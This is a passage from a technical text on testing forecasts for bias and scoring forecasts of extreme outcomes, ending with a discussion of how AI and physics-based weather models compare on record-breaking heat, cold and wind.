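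The tracking signal has two serious weaknesses. When all the errors have the same sign, its magnitude equals the number of periods, however small the errors are. Five errors of 0.01 give the same signal as five errors of 100. The fixed limit of ±4 is also too strict for long records. Even if errors are independent, normal and unbiased, their running total tends to drift further from zero over time, and the signal's standard deviation after n periods is about 1.25√n. The signal is therefore outside the limit about 31% of the time after 10 periods and 75% of the time after 100. A limit of about ±2.5√n would keep the false-alarm rate near 5% on any one date, though checking every period would still produce more false alarms than checking once.

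In 1964, Trigg proposed a version that avoids this drift. It divides a weighted average of the errors by a weighted average of their absolute values, so the ratio always lies between −1 and 1. Both averages give recent periods more weight. When the newest error has a weight of 0.1, a ratio above 0.51 or below −0.51 suggests that the errors aren't random.

### Splitting the mean squared error

A significance test doesn't measure how much of a model's error comes from bias. The economist Henri Theil addressed this question by splitting the mean squared error into three parts:

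MSE = ē² + (s_F − s_Y)² + 2(1 − r) × s_F × s_Y

Here s_F and s_Y are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, calculated with divisor n, and r is the correlation between them. The first part is bias in the mean. The second is large when the forecasts vary much more or much less than the outcomes. The third is large when forecasts and outcomes don't move together.

Model A's mean squared error is 16.6 and its squared mean error is 16, so bias makes up 96% of the mean squared error. For models B and C, the bias share is 0%. C's bias does change, but the effect falls entirely within the other two parts of the mean squared error, so a bias share of 0% doesn't rule out conditional bias.

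The second part of Theil's split, unequal variation, can also make the best possible forecast look faulty. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster who predicts everything predictable makes forecasts with a standard deviation of 6 and a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes. The mean squared error is 64. Theil's split assigns 16 of this, or 25%, to unequal variation, even though good forecasts normally vary less than the outcomes.

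Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, built on Theil's work with a split that avoids this problem:

MSE = ē² + (1 − b)² × s_F² + (1 − r²) × s_Y²

where b is the slope of a line fitted to a plot of outcomes against forecasts. In the example, b = 0.6 × 10/6 = 1, so the middle part is zero and all 64 counts as unpredictable error. The first two parts are the error that a linear correction could have removed, if the forecaster had known the line beforehand. In one set of consumer spending forecasts for 1953–63, they made up 88% of the mean squared error, 76% from the mean and 12% from the slope.

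### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The same line leads to the best-known test of forecast bias, the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression:

Y = a + bF + u

where F is the forecast, Y the outcome and u the remaining error. The null hypothesis is that a = 0 and b = 1, which means that when the model forecasts 50, the outcome is on average 50, and likewise for every other forecast. Analysts test both conditions jointly, because the estimates of a and b are strongly related. If b is below 1, high forecasts tend to be too high compared with low ones.

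Rejecting the hypothesis that the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasts are biased overall. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that these values are sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The mean error is zero whenever a + b × (mean forecast) equals the mean forecast, and many other pairs of a and b satisfy this. The direct test for overall bias is therefore the t test of the mean error.

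*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (Seong and Lee, 2025) estimates a = 1.56 and b = 0.42 for forecasts four quarters ahead, and the joint test rejects (p < 0.01). But the average forecast was 2.46%, for which the line gives an outcome of 2.59%, so the mean error is only 0.13 percentage points (t = 0.30). The line also implies that a forecast of 3.5% is too high by about 0.5 points on average and a forecast of 1.5% is too low by about 0.7. These opposite errors nearly cancel, so the forecasts have a conditional bias but no detectable overall bias.

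The regression can also reject good forecasts. In *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1987), Webb simulated 1,000 random walks of 100 periods and forecast each with its latest value, which is the best possible forecast. At the 5% level the test should have rejected about 50, but it rejected 189. The usual critical values don't apply when a series wanders without returning to a fixed mean, as many economic series seem to do. The t test of the mean error works properly here because the errors are the independent steps of the walk.

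Webb also warns about the choice of outcome data. Statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes years later. In the 1970s, the first official estimates of US inflation were biased predictors of the revised figures. A forecaster who relied on those early estimates may look biased when compared with the revised data, even if they overlooked nothing available at the time.

### Adding conditions

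To look for a specific conditional bias, an analyst can regress the errors on facts known when the forecasts were made:

e = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + u

The null hypothesis is that every coefficient is zero. The facts could be the season, the latest known error or the forecast itself. If x₁ is 1 on holidays and 0 on other days, c₁ is the difference in mean error between the two kinds of day. In the earlier example, where the model forecasts the average number of emergency calls every day, the forecasts are too low by an average of about 18 calls on the 76 holidays. If the errors have a standard deviation of 24 calls, t for the holidays alone is about 6.5, although the overall mean error is zero.

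For Model C, a test using a variable that marks the second half shows a mean error of +4 in the first half and −4 in the second. The t-statistic for the difference is about 15 in absolute value. This would be convincing if the analyst had chosen the split beforehand, for example because a new season began in period 6. A split chosen after looking at the errors provides much weaker evidence, because with enough candidate splits, one will usually look significant by chance.

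The conditions also have to exclude the outcome, since sorting forecasts by how high the outcome turned out can make even a good model look biased. Seong and Lee split the Bank of Korea's forecasts by whether inflation was above or below the bank's target at the time of the forecast. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the t-statistic was −3.12 when inflation was below target and 1.69 when it was above, which suggests that the bank's forecasts lean towards its target. But the inflation rate used for the split covers the quarter in which the bank published the forecast, and that quarter is half of the forecast period, so the split partly depends on the same surprises in inflation that caused the forecast errors.

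Their results for three quarters ahead don't have this overlap. Over all 25 forecasts, the mean error was −0.30 points and t was only −0.64. After the split, t was −2.03 for the group below the target and 1.89 for the group above it, both significant at the 5% level in their one-sided tests. This is better evidence of a bias towards the target, although one group has only 15 forecasts and the other 10.

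### When the forecast may not target the mean

The t test and the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression assume that the forecaster is aiming at the mean. But a forecaster can deliberately aim above or below it because errors in one direction are worse, as in the earlier example of staffing for emergency calls. If the forecaster has named a quantile as the target, the test is whether the right share of outcomes falls at or below the forecast. For a 75% quantile, for example, that share should be about 75%, and a binomial test can check whether the actual share is too far from that. Model B's outcomes were below its forecasts in seven of ten periods, which fits a 75% quantile well.

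The loss from forecasting too low or too high is often unknown, so Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, estimate it from the forecasts. They assume a loss of α|e|ᵖ when a forecast is too low and (1 − α)|e|ᵖ when it is too high. With p = 1, the target is the α-quantile. With p = 2 and α = 0.5, the loss is half the squared error, so the target is the mean.

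For p = 2, the simplest estimate of α is the total size of the negative errors divided by the total size of all the errors. It can be calculated from two common measures:

α = (MAE − ME) / (2 × MAE)

This gives 0 for Model A and 0.5 for B and C. An α of 0 would mean that forecasting too low carries no penalty, which no forecaster is likely to believe. For less extreme biases, some value of α can always explain the mean error, so a test needs to add further conditions and check whether a single α can explain the errors under all of them. Model C fails this test because its errors imply an α of 0 in the first half and 1 in the second.

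The same three economists applied the test to 108 professional forecasters of US output growth in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). When they assumed symmetric squared loss, the test rejected 19 to 56 of them at the 5% level, depending on the conditions. When they let α vary, most sets of conditions gave either no rejections or about five, the number expected by chance. Most estimates of α were between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the loss from a forecast that is too high is 1.5 times the loss from one that is too low by the same amount.

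Modest differences in cost could therefore explain most of the apparent bias, but nobody measured the forecasters' costs, so the results don't show that such differences existed. Each forecaster also had a short record, sometimes only 20 quarters, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the test has little power to detect faulty forecasts in samples of that size.

In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) address another uncertainty, which is whether a forecaster reported a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value). Each target needs its own version of the error. The mean uses the ordinary error, and the median uses only the sign of the error. For the mode, they use a function that gives most weight to small errors and narrows as the sample grows. If the forecasts are good, the chosen version of the error should average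 zero and be uncorrelated with anything the forecaster knew.

Researchers tested nearly 4,000 answers from a survey that asked Americans to predict their own earnings. They rejected the hypotheses that the answers were forecasts of the mean or the median, but not that they were forecasts of the mode, which suggests that people reported the income they considered most likely. Federal Reserve staff forecasts of economic growth were consistent with the mean but not with the median or mode.

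This approach can't identify the target if the outcomes have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, because the mean, median and mode are then equal. It can still reject all three. For younger people with below-median incomes, no mixture of the three fitted the answers.

### Many series and short records

Averaging signed percentage errors is a poor way to measure overall forecast bias across many series. Davydenko and Goodwin simulated 1,000 series with skewed outcomes and a constant forecast that was too low by 17.8% of the mean. The average percentage error was −5.5%, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts were too high. As with MAPE, the average gives too much weight to errors in periods with low outcomes.

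They propose dividing each series' mean forecast by its mean outcome, taking the geometric mean of these ratios across series and subtracting the result from 1. In the simulation this gave 17.6%, close to the true figure. But if the forecasts for a single series are all zero, its ratio and the geometric mean are both zero, so the measure is 100% regardless of the other series. Companies that forecast the median sales of slow-selling products will often have such series.

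Testing each series separately produces false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products have biased forecasts and a test at the 5% level detects 90 of them. It will also flag about 45 of the 900 unbiased ones, so about a third of the flagged products will have unbiased forecasts. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. With 1,000 products this requires a t-statistic beyond about ±4.1, so the test will miss many real biases.

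The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most q × k/1,000, and flags the first k products. With q = 10%, on average at most 10% of the flagged products are false alarms if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. False alarms are also a concern when an analyst runs several of the tests in this section on one model and reports only the most striking result.

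Series that share shocks also provide less evidence than they seem to. In a recession, sales of most products may fall below their forecasts at the same time, so 1,000 products observed for one year may amount to little more than one unusual year. Davydenko and Goodwin suggest treating each series as one observation when errors are related within series but not between them. If a common shock affects all the series, it's better to average the errors across series for each date and test the resulting sequence.

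With short records, the more common mistake is to miss a real bias. The table shows how many independent, normally distributed errors a t test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a constant bias at the 5% level.

| Bias, in standard deviations of the error | Errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 10 |

With 12 monthly errors, the chance of detecting a bias of half a standard deviation is only about 35%. Detecting it with overlapping forecasts takes even more data. A study that finds no significant bias should therefore report the confidence interval for the mean error, to show how large the bias could plausibly be.

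A short record may also not include a rare event that the forecaster rightly allowed for. Webb gives the example of Russian share prices in 1916, which might look too low in a test that ended before the revolution.

### Correcting forecasts with past errors

The simplest way to correct a systematic bias adds the average of all earlier errors to the next forecast:

corrected forecast = Fₜ + (e₁ + … + eₜ₋₁)/(t − 1)

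For Model A, the first error is 3, so the forecast for period 2 goes up by 3 and its error falls from 5 to 2. The average of the first two errors is 4, so adding 4 to the forecast for period 3 removes its error of 4. The table compares the original and corrected forecasts over periods 2 to 10.

| Model | MAE, original | MAE, corrected | Maximum, original | Maximum, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
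| A | 4.11 | 0.69 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3.22 | 3.85 | 12 | 12.6 |
| C | 4.11 | 3.56 | 5 | 8 |

The correction works very well for Model A because its bias is constant. Model B has no stable mean bias to remove, so the correction mostly adds noise. Using the median of past errors instead would lower Model B's MAE slightly, to 3.11, but raise its maximum absolute error to 13.

Model C's result is more misleading. The correction removes most of the error in periods 2 to 5, which lowers the MAE. In period 6 the bias reverses, but the correction still adds 4 to a forecast already 4 too high, so the error becomes −8. The corrected forecasts stay too high for the rest of the test, and the mean error over the nine periods moves from −0.33 to −3.12. An analyst who looked only at the MAE would conclude that the correction had worked, although it increased both the overall bias and the largest absolute error.

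Adding only the latest error to the forecast adapts faster. It cuts C's MAE to 2.0, although the maximum is still 8 because the reversal can't be predicted from the earlier errors. But it adds more noise for A and B, so A's MAE is 1.11 instead of 0.69, and B's rises to 4.78 with a maximum of 15. The correction adapts more slowly for forecasts h steps ahead, because the latest h − 1 errors aren't known yet.

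If a bias μ is constant and the errors are otherwise independent with standard deviation σ, correcting with the average of m past errors removes μ² from the mean squared error but adds σ²/m. The correction helps if the bias is larger than σ/√m, the standard error of the mean. With 25 past errors, this threshold is 0.2σ. A t test at the 5% level requires an observed mean error of about 0.4σ, so a forecaster who waits for a significant result will miss some useful corrections. Adding half the average error is a reasonable compromise, since it removes three-quarters of μ² and adds only a quarter of σ²/m.

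Real biases are often less stable than this calculation assumes. Wharton Econometrics' inflation forecasts failed the Mincer–Zarnowitz test over 1970–84. Webb corrected 32 of them in sequence, each time estimating the regression only from earlier quarters, but the corrected forecasts had a slightly higher RMSE than the published ones. Seong and Lee found that corrections based on this regression also consistently failed to help for the Bank of Korea.

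Seong and Lee tested four other corrections, based on recent mean errors or on the previous error, each with and without the split by inflation target. They conclude that these generally improved accuracy, but in their separate results for 2016–2019 and 2020–2024, the corrections lowered the RMSE in only 10 of 32 combinations of method, horizon and period, eight of them in 2016–2019. In 2020–2024, correcting by recent mean errors raised the RMSE at all four horizons, by 22% to 30%. They attribute this to the same problem as in Model C, that an average of past errors adjusts too slowly when the bias changes sign.

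## Judging forecasts of extreme outcomes

An ambulance service can judge how well a model handles extremes by looking at the days with the largest forecast errors or the days with the most calls. These are often different days, because a model can forecast a very busy day well and have a large error on an ordinary one. The maximum absolute error does not show whether the forecast was too high or too low, and looking only at the busiest days can make an unbiased model seem to forecast too low.

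### How selecting extreme outcomes creates apparent bias

Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of X, which a forecaster can predict, and ε, which is noise that nobody can predict. X and ε are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The ideal forecast is X, and its error is ε, which averages zero overall and for every value of the forecast.

The outcome has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Because X and ε have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given outcome:

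E(ε | Y = y) = y/2

When the outcome is 3, for example, the forecast was on average 1.5. To extend this to all outcomes above a threshold, we need the mean of a standard normal variable counting only its values above k. This is φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k)), where φ is the normal density. Among outcomes more than k standard deviations above average, the mean error is therefore

E(ε | Y > k√2) = (√2/2) × φ(k)/(1 − Φ(k))

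| Cases selected | Share of all cases | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome above average | 50% | 0.56 |
| Outcome more than 1 standard deviation above average | 16% | 1.08 |
| Outcome more than 2 standard deviations above average | 2.3% | 1.68 |
| Outcome more than 3 standard deviations above average | 0.13% | 2.32 |
| Forecast more than 2 standard deviations above average | 2.3% | 0 |
| Largest 5% of absolute errors | 5% | 0 |

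An extreme outcome usually combines a high predictable part with some upward noise. Selecting days by outcome drops those when the forecaster issued the same forecast but the noise was low. Selecting by forecast keeps those days, so the mean error stays at zero. The largest absolute errors also average zero here because they are equally likely to be positive or negative. Only about a third of the outcomes beyond two standard deviations produce errors in the largest 5%.

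The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove that an ideal forecast of the mean is too low on average for outcomes above any threshold, as long as outcomes on both sides of the threshold are possible. For a given forecast, raising the threshold can't make the apparent bias smaller.

The effect is smaller when the outcome is more predictable. For outcomes more than two standard deviations above the mean, the forecast is too low by 1.19 standard deviations on average if noise makes up half of the outcome's variance, as here, and by 0.24 if noise makes up a tenth.

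Correcting this apparent bias would make the forecasts worse overall. Adding 1.68 to every forecast cuts the RMSE on outcomes beyond two standard deviations from 1.84 to 0.75, but it raises the overall RMSE from 1 to 1.95 and makes the forecasts too high by an average of 1.68.

### The forecaster's dilemma

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a deliberately biased one score best. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, with a third of the variance predictable and the rest noise. The "perfect" forecast is the predictable part, the "unconditional" forecast is always zero, the long-run average, and the "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to the perfect one. The mean errors in the table follow from this design.

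| Forecast | Long-run mean error | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, top 5% of outcomes | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | −2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's MAE is almost four times that of the perfect forecast. But for the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lowest errors of the three. By the formula above, the perfect forecast is too low by about 1.4 on average for those outcomes, while the extremist is too high by about 1.1.

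Forecasters who are judged only after a disaster have a reason to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and give the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, as an example. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. In 2015, the supreme court cleared the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

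The same problem arises in business. Tichy describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, and its managers then ask whether the forecast had predicted such high demand. If they ask only when stock runs out, a forecaster can look good by exaggerating demand, since nobody checks the forecast on the other days.

The dilemma weakens when outcomes are easy to predict. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecast scored best even on the extreme outcomes when the noise was small enough.

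To check for bias at the extremes, an analyst should group cases by forecast rather than by outcome, much as the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression conditions on the forecast. But this test doesn't rank models fairly, because it leaves out any model that never forecasts an extreme.

One practical remedy is to add less extreme cases. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) is a set of case studies of dangerous weather from 2020 to 2024. For heat waves, freezes and severe storms, it also includes marginal events, on which a model that always forecasts extremes should do worse.

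### Threshold-weighted scores

A more general remedy is to score every case but emphasise the extremes. Multiplying each penalty by a weight that depends on the outcome doesn't work because, as Lerch and colleagues explain, the forecaster then does best by reporting the true probabilities multiplied by the same weights and rescaled. If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the forecaster does best by reporting that the outcome is certain to exceed the threshold. For single-number forecasts, Gneiting shows that weighting changes which number scores best on average.

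The weights should instead apply to levels of the outcome, chosen beforehand. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which GIFT-Eval uses for whole forecast distributions, makes this possible:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two over all levels z, while the threshold-weighted CRPS includes only levels above a threshold t. The threshold-weighted version still penalizes false alarms, in which the forecast gave some probability to values above t but the outcome stayed below.

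In the simulation, with a threshold at the top 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average score is 0.575 and the perfect forecast's is 0.018, where lower is better. But the unconditional forecast scores 0.019, almost the same as the perfect one. The ordinary CRPS separates these two much more clearly, with 0.57 for the unconditional forecast and 0.46 for the perfect one. Concentrating on rare outcomes leaves less information for telling good forecasts apart.

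Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no score can assess the highest possible outcome or common measures of how heavy a tail is. Suppose demand for a product follows one of two distributions, whose highest possible values are 100 and 200. If there is any chance that demand follows the second, the highest possible demand is 200.

No scoring function can always give the lowest expected penalty to a forecaster who reports the true highest value. Suppose one did. Reporting 100 would then have a lower expected penalty than reporting 200 if demand certainly followed the distribution that ends at 100, and a higher one if demand certainly followed the one that ends at 200. As the chance of the higher distribution rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the two expected penalties changes in a straight line, so the two reports must tie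 somewhere in between. But the true highest value there is 200, so reporting 200 should have the lower expected penalty, which contradicts the tie.

Asking the forecaster for a second quantity doesn't solve this problem. That approach does work for the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which an analyst can score together with the quantile where the worst 5% begins. Asking for the whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either, because a forecaster can mix in a tiny probability of a much heavier tail and hardly change the expected score. Given enough data, a test can judge the stated probability of exceeding a particular level, but it can't verify a claim about the worst possible outcome.

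### Record-breaking weather

These problems are central to a 2026 dispute about AI weather models. Traditional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can forecast conditions more extreme than those in their training data.

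Researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme value between 1979 and 2017 as the record. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Over land outside Antarctica, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records that were broken in 2020. The number of independent events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

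Across all cases, the AI models generally had lower RMSEs than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. In record-breaking cases, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every horizon for heat, cold and wind. The AI models' forecasts were too low for heat and wind records and too high for cold ones, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES showed much less of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models' forecasts have something like a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

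Underprediction that grows as outcomes become more extreme is, by itself, weak evidence for a cap. The ideal forecast in the earlier example has no cap, yet it is too low by 1.68 for outcomes beyond two standard deviations and by 2.32 beyond three. HRES's smaller errors on the same kind of events are stronger evidence.

To address the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases by forecast, keeping only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use had forecast a record. HRES again had the lower error. This check removes the selection on outcomes, but it leaves many fewer cases and excludes every case in which only one model forecast a record. It therefore omits false alarms that only HRES produced, as well as records that HRES forecast correctly and GraphCast missed.

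### Counting misses and false alarms

Zhang also co-authored a follow-up that examines these omissions, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compares HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Aurora, on forecasts for 2022, scoring all four against the same data. The table gives the results for heat records, pooled over horizons from one to ten days.

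| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

HRES catches more heat records partly because it forecasts far more of them, and some of those forecasts are false alarms. Biegert and colleagues show that the ranking of models depends on how a score treats false alarms.

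The outcome-weighted mean squared error averages squared errors only over cases in which a record occurred, so it ignores false alarms. The forecast with the lowest expected score is the average of the outcomes above the record, however unlikely a record is. HRES generally did best by this measure for heat, cold and wind, much as in the original study.

The threshold-weighted mean squared error covers every case. Robert Taggart constructed it in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) by splitting the squared error into one part for values below a threshold t and one for values above it. For high extremes, the score is

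S(x, y) = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(x − t)₊(y − x)

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This belongs to the family of functions consistent for the mean, with φ(z) = (z − t)₊². If both the forecast and the outcome are below the threshold, the penalty is zero.

Suppose the record is 40°C. If the forecast is 38°C and the temperature reaches 42°C, the forecast is a miss. If the forecast is 42°C and the temperature reaches only 38°C, it is a false alarm. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases, but the threshold-weighted penalty is 4 for the miss and 12 for the false alarm. The rest of each squared error belongs to the part of the score for values below 40°C.

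By this score, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer horizons, and Aurora generally did best. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat records, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's. Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, and found that the models differed mainly in calibration.

They also raise an objection to the threshold-weighted score. It rewards forecasts of the mean, and developers often train AI models to minimise squared error, which also favours forecasting the mean. HRES instead produces one physically possible course of the weather. The score could therefore favour the AI models because of how they were trained. Its threefold penalty for false alarms is also wrong for a user who loses more from an unexpected heatwave than from an unnecessary warning.

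The earlier normal example shows how much the type of forecast matters. One forecaster gives the ideal forecast X. The other knows the same facts but gives a random draw from the possible outcomes, which is X plus new noise independent of ε but with the same distribution. The threshold is again two standard deviations above the average outcome.

| Forecast | Extremes missed | False share of forecast extremes | RMSE on actual extremes |
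|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mean | 94% | 39% | 1.84 |
| One possible outcome | 82% | 82% | 2.09 |

The random draw misses fewer extremes and raises more false alarms, which resembles the difference between HRES and Aurora. But it also has a higher RMSE on the extremes, because the added noise is unrelated to which days will be extreme. HRES's extra variability alone therefore doesn't explain its lower error on actual records. HRES may have information that the AI models lack, or it may forecast too high in general. Or the AI models may fall short even of the true mean, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. The data used for scoring could also favour HRES.

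Another approach is to correct each model's forecasts before scoring them. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each single-number forecast into a distribution, using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model. They required only that a higher forecast not lead to a lower distribution. They then scored these distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

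In the 2020 data, GraphCast beat HRES at every horizon on monthly records for temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall. This comparison measures how useful the forecasts could be after correction, because the method uses the test outcomes. Anyone using the uncorrected forecasts still has to deal with their bias. The follow-up applied the same approach to the 2022 data and found a smaller advantage for the AI models. HRES no longer won consistently, and no AI model did either.

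### Probability forecasts of records

For warnings, a probability is more useful than either kind of single-number forecast. In the normal example, the forecaster who knows X can calculate the chance of an extreme outcome. Warning whenever that chance exceeds 10% catches 57% of the extremes, and 79% of the warnings are false. Warnings based on the random draw catch only 18% of the extremes, and a slightly higher share of them are false. The 10% rule would suit a user for whom a missed extreme is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

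Forecasters usually estimate such probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the possible outcomes. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated probability of a new record is 20%. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking weather in 2022. Both used the threshold-weighted CRPS and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

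Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind over land. The table shows how much lower their threshold-weighted CRPS was than the physics-based ensemble's, with ERA5 as the reference. A negative number means the AI ensemble did worse.

| Records | AI ensembles | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | All four | 18% to 34% | 2% to 10% |
| Cold | All four | 34% to 41% | 9% to 17% |
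| Wind | ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 | 16% to 19% | Still positive, but smaller |
| Wind | GenCast-mini | −29% | Still negative |

At thresholds two local standard deviations past the old records, the AI ensembles' heat advantage two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. Much of this advantage came from giving less probability to extremes that never occurred. The physics-based ensemble forecast heat this extreme about eight times as often as it happened. Only 28 such cases occurred, many of them possibly from the same events, so the larger advantage doesn't mean that the AI ensembles were very good at forecasting enormous heat records.

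WeatherNext 2's results show the same pattern for record heat. Its threshold-weighted CRPS for heat two days ahead was 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, but 99% of that improvement came from cases in which no record was set. When a record was set, its ordinary CRPS was 3% higher than the ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but a city preparing for a heatwave may care more about the cases with a record.

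Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found a broader advantage, though they tested only heat. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and the score of WeatherGen, an operational version of the AI model GenCast, was 21% better. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by only 14%.

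The AI ensembles also missed fewer records entirely. Depending on the horizon, 39% to 45% of the heat records were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. With the statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble did as well as the AI ensembles on this measure, at 9% to 16%. The measure includes only records that occurred, so an ensemble could score better by spreading its forecasts too widely. The corrected ensemble did give records too much probability overall.

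Wessel and colleagues also argue that HRES does well on records because a single simulation isn't pulled towards the mean. They found that HRES was above the physics-based ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record cases. A random draw from the same distribution would be above it only about half the time, even on days that turned out extreme. So HRES must either forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble or share something with the data used to score it.

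### The effect of the reference data

Because no perfect measurement of the whole globe exists, weather studies score forecasts against either ERA5 or an analysis, which is an estimate of current conditions that weather centres use to start a forecast. In these studies, the analysis comes from the same high-resolution system as HRES. The two datasets differ most on extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat-record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

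To measure how much this matters, Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the single-number forecasts for 2020, on a coarser grid. They kept the same set of records, identified in ERA5, and changed only the data used to calculate the errors. The table gives the RMSE of forecasts made two days ahead by two of their models.

| Records | Model | RMSE against ERA5 | RMSE against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
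| Heat | HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| Heat | GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind | HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind | GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat records, GraphCast does better than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but worse when both are scored against the HRES analysis, although the forecasts and events are identical. The ranking for cold records also reverses. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the HRES analysis. This is common practice because it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. For records, it can introduce another selection effect, because records picked from ERA5 will include cases in which ERA5 was too extreme, and only the AI models were scored against those values.

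Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with operational AI models using the HRES analysis as the reference for both, and HRES still had lower errors on record-breaking events. Using the same reference removes the mismatch, but the HRES analysis is the reference that favours HRES in the table.

The ensemble results also depend on the reference. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the HRES analysis, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage at the heat record, though most regained it at higher thresholds. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had adapted to that analysis, remained ahead. Wessel and colleagues found the reverse for their operational AI ensembles, which were clearly ahead when judged against the HRES analysis but had mixed results when judged against ERA5. A model tends to do better when the reference resembles the data used to train or start it.

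Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. These aren't fully independent of the two reference datasets, which incorporate them, but no AI model in the comparison had trained on them directly. Against these measurements, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% better at 72 hours and 16% better at 84 hours. These results make it less likely that the AI advantage for heat comes only from the choice of reference.

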